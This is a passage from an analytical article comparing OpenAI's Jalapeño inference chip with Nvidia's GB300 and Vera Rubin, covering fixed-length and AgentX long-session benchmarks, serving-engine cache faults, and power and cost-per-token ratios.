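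To avoid the doubt about speculative decoding on random text, SemiAnalysis worked with the developers of open-source engines on a way to set a fixed number of drafted tokens that the large model accepts. The comparison then depends on whether that number is realistic.

### Parts of a server that 8k/1k leaves idle

A fixed-length test creates a prompt, answers it and throws the cache away. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, production agents pay for cache management, routing and several other tasks that a single-turn 8k/1k test doesn't show at all. Quilici and colleagues describe many faults that engineers found and fixed with AgentX, including these:

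| Part of the system | Its job in a long session | What engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Keep the history until the next turn | AMD's ATOM engine discarded most of its matches; a fix raised the hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45% |
| Router | Send each turn to the chips that hold its cache | One GB200 layout reached a hit rate of 28.8% when 96.0% was possible |
| Host memory | Hold caches that don't fit in the accelerators' memory | Using it raised vLLM's output on DeepSeek V4 by 81.7%, compared with recomputing the history |
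| Cache transfer | Move caches from prefill chips to decode chips | A fix in TensorRT-LLM cut the 99th-percentile delay from 26.74 seconds to 0.125 |
| Scheduler | Divide time between new prompts and answers in progress | A change to SGLang raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds |
| Tokeniser | Turn the growing text into tokens | TensorRT-LLM cut the average time from 185.1 to 11.3 milliseconds by converting only the new part |

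The scheduler matters especially for Jalapeño because OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same chips. With 8,000-token prompts, prefill interrupts decode only briefly. But if an agent returns after its cache is gone, the chips have to process 142,000 tokens, which could block other users' answers.

Long sessions can also expose wrong answers. In one test on a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, SGLang retrieved only 2 of 128 items correctly because it had put parts of the cache in the wrong places. After a fix, it retrieved all 128. The faulty version would still have looked fast in a speed test, and the short maths problems SemiAnalysis used to check Jalapeño would not have tested that part of the software.

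AMD's experience shows how poorly simple tests can predict performance on long sessions. Its MI355X ran Kimi K3 on short single-turn requests from the day the model came out, but in the first week the same software was unusable on long sessions. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* traces another problem, the poor use of host memory by the chip's servers, to a missing function for copying many pieces of memory at once. A fixed-length test would never have called that function.

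How Nvidia's own systems rank against each other also depends on the model. On MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-GPU servers beat the GB200 and GB300 racks on throughput per dollar, partly because the racks' routing software had become the bottleneck. Larger models can favour the racks. Kimi K3, for example, doesn't fit on a single eight-GPU B200 server.

### How Jalapeño might do on long sessions

Jalapeño's hardware looks well suited to AgentX. During decode, the chips read each user's cache separately, so with many long sessions they can read more cache data than model weights. Jalapeño has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per kilowatt of rated power, compared with 5.7 for GB300.

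GB300 has more memory per chip, but Jalapeño has more per kilowatt, so GB300 loses its memory advantage when power is the limit. With DeepSeek R1 loaded, a tray of eight Jalapeño chips would have room for about 190 caches of 128,000 tokens, at nearly 8 GB each, and eight GB300s would have room for about 250. That is about 34 caches per rated kilowatt for Jalapeño and 22 for GB300.

These totals assume that the chips divide each cache among themselves. Quilici and colleagues point out that with tensor parallelism, every chip can store a full copy. That would cut the number of DeepSeek caches that fit on a Jalapeño tray from about 190 to 24. At 8,000 tokens, each copy takes up only half a gigabyte, so OpenAI could have tested with a layout that would run out of memory on long sessions. Engineers can avoid the duplication by splitting the cache by position in the text, but they have to write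 and tune software to do so.

Each Jalapeño tray's host has 1.5 TB of memory, about as much as the tray has left for caches after loading DeepSeek R1. Quilici and colleagues find host memory most useful when it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the cache space on the accelerators, so Jalapeño falls below that range with this model. Their test of an eight-GPU B300 server used 3 TB of host memory. A larger model would raise Jalapeño's ratio by leaving less cache space on the chips.

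The main uncertainty is Teacup, OpenAI's serving engine. OpenAI has long served agents on GPUs, so it probably understands the routing and caching problems well. But mature engines such as vLLM and SGLang had serious faults when their developers first ran AgentX, so a new engine on a new chip is likely to have some too.

### Vera Rubin

Shan and colleagues think Rubin, Nvidia's next GPU generation, is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell is. Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors. In August 2026 it was starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

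| | Jalapeño | Rubin, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Design sent for manufacturing | November 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | 216 GiB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | About 22 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillions of operations per second) | 13,400 (B0) | 35,000 |
| Power rating | 700 W | 1,800–2,300 W |

Per rated watt, Jalapeño has roughly twice Rubin's memory bandwidth and about the same peak arithmetic as the 1,800-watt version of Rubin. It has almost four times GB300's bandwidth per rated watt, so much of the advantage Jalapeño got from newer memory is lost in a comparison with Rubin.

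The cloud company CoreWeave published the Rubin results in July. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026) that CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and that SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers. The Rubin figures therefore had less outside checking than Jalapeño's. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 with 8k/1k requests, as OpenAI did, but used MTP and separate chips for prefill and decode. It counted only output tokens and divided them by all-in utility power.

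From these figures, Shan and colleagues conclude that Jalapeño produces more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost the same number per dollar, even though Jalapeño used ordinary decoding. If both results hold at the same speed per user, a megawatt of Jalapeño capacity must cost more to own than a megawatt of Rubin. An operator short of power would then prefer Jalapeño, and one with a fixed budget would have little reason to prefer either.

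Shan and colleagues don't say how large the lead per megawatt is. Comparing each chip with GB300 on DeepSeek R1, using rack or all-in power, gives a rough check. The Jalapeño ratios below are estimates from the power figures in earlier sections, and the Rubin ratios come from Ibarra and colleagues.

| Speed per user | Jalapeño's lead over GB300 with MTP | Rubin's lead over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, near peak throughput | About 1.1× | About 2× |
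| About 170 tokens per second | About 2.7× | Between 2× and 4× |
| 300 tokens per second | No published figure | 5.4× |

On these estimates, Rubin would do almost twice as much work per megawatt as Jalapeño near peak throughput, and the two would be close at 170 tokens per second. To match Rubin near peak throughput, Jalapeño's whole system would have to use only about 0.7 kilowatts per chip instead of the estimated 1.25, and the chip alone is rated at 0.7. SemiAnalysis may have used different power or throughput figures, but the published ratios are hard to reconcile with Jalapeño leading across the whole range.

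Its conclusion is more plausible for fast answers. Rubin's throughput falls to 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt when each user gets 300 tokens per second, and to 70,703 when each gets 350. Jalapeño can serve one user at 700 tokens per second without MTP.

The 5.4 in the table also needs a correction. Shan and colleagues present it as Rubin's general advantage over GB200, but in the detailed comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, it is Rubin's lead over GB300 at 300 tokens per second, a speed GB200 cannot reach. Ibarra and colleagues call this GB300's last, barely viable setting. As with OpenAI's ratio of 104, the figure is large because the slower system has almost no throughput left at that speed.

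### Whether to compare early software with early software

Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with Rubin's from July and GB200's from 2025, so that all three chips had early software. New chips get faster as engineers tune them, so comparing a new chip with a mature one can understate how good the new hardware is.

A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had been less enthusiastic about this method. Nvidia's charts had compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues, who include Shan, accepted that this early baseline was fair in some ways, but they considered results from the same month more useful and pointed out that Nvidia's most striking ratios all came from the old baseline. Rubin's lead was about tenfold over GB200 with 2025 software at 150 tokens per second per user, and two- to fourfold over GB300 with July 2026 software at nearby speeds.

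The same-month comparison is more useful to a buyer, who can use today's software on either system. Comparing chips at the same stage of development is more useful for judging what a chip might eventually do, but a chip's age doesn't show how mature its software is. Rubin can run code written for Blackwell, so its engineers began with more than a year of earlier work. GB200's engineers had to rewrite much of their code because Blackwell couldn't run the previous generation's code. OpenAI started from nothing, then concentrated on a few models with a lot of help from its coding agent.

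All of these results will probably improve. CoreWeave calls its Rubin measurement "a starting point" and says its GB200 results improved substantially in the months after launch. The early comparison shows that Jalapeño is competitive with Rubin, but it is poor evidence of which chip will be ahead in 2027, when OpenAI expects to have Jalapeño in large numbers.

### The case for GB300, and the B0 chip

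OpenAI still had good reasons to use GB300. Rubin had no InferenceX entry when OpenAI published. Quilici and colleagues had written the day before that it would arrive later that month. OpenAI said it compared Jalapeño with "leading commercially available" systems, and GB300 fits that description better than a Rubin rack, which was only starting to ship. GB300 also had mature software, which made the test harder for Jalapeño in that respect.

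OpenAI could have added CoreWeave's Rubin curve to its DeepSeek chart, since the model and request lengths were the same. It would have had to convert the units and rely on unverified results from a pre-production rack. Even so, readers would have had a better idea of how long Jalapeño's lead might last.

The chips OpenAI deploys should also be better than those it tested. Shan and colleagues expect a 25 percent gain per watt from B0, but this was only a projection in August because B0 was still in the factory.

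The benefit to a data centre depends on how B0 achieves the gain. If each chip does 25 percent more work at the same power, the rack does 25 percent more work per watt. If each chip does the same work with 20 percent less power, it saves 140 of the about 1,250 watts the whole system uses per chip, and the rack's work per watt rises by only about 13 percent.

Even the full 25 percent wouldn't close the estimated gap with Rubin near peak throughput. Together with the 11 percent that MTP seems to have added to GB300's peak, it would raise the ratio of Jalapeño's throughput to GB300's from about 1.1 to 1.5, compared with an estimated 2 for Rubin.

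### Nvidia's results

Nvidia does not appear to have replied directly to OpenAI's comparison. On 26 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, IT Brief New Zealand reported Nvidia's own results for Vera Rubin. Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on AgentX, using DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user, and claims up to 35 times lower cost per token.

Nvidia ran these tests itself and published the results before SemiAnalysis had finished reviewing them. Rubin's 30-fold lead is its maximum, measured at one speed, and is much larger than its lead on DeepSeek R1 in CoreWeave's test. GB300 may have been close to its speed limit on the newer model, which would inflate the ratio. Longer sessions may also favour Rubin's larger and faster memory. A buyer would need results across the full range of speeds to tell how much each factor contributed.

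NVIDIA also says the fixed-length tests are in "maintenance mode" on InferenceX and are less representative now that agents are the leading workload. This is a fair criticism of relying on 8k/1k alone, and SemiAnalysis largely agrees. But Quilici and colleagues still value fixed-length results as a baseline because they show how fast the chip and its kernels are without caching and routing.

OpenAI's Jalapeño results can't be compared with Nvidia's AgentX results because they use different models and workloads. Multiplying Nvidia's figure of 30 by any of OpenAI's ratios would be meaningless. CoreWeave's DeepSeek R1 test is the closest thing to a common measurement.

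### Developments after August 2026

SemiAnalysis has since added Rubin to InferenceX. On 25 November 2026, it listed both Vera Rubin NVL72 and Jalapeño among the chips it benchmarks. The list doesn't show who ran the Jalapeño tests, whether they used A0 or B0, or whether they included AgentX, so it isn't evidence that SemiAnalysis has reproduced OpenAI's results.

OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Axios reported that the company expected to have only a limited number of systems by then. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, improving the software and testing more models. Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI would gather reliability data with its data-centre partners through January, which suggests that the first systems will serve partly as a trial. The November list does not show whether any had gone into service.

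Outside testing would be easier if other companies could buy or rent the chip. Roach (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that OpenAI had not ruled out a wider release, though it expected to have its "hands full" with the chip for a long time. OpenAI plans to keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers, so it could run AgentX on Jalapeño and Rubin side by side.
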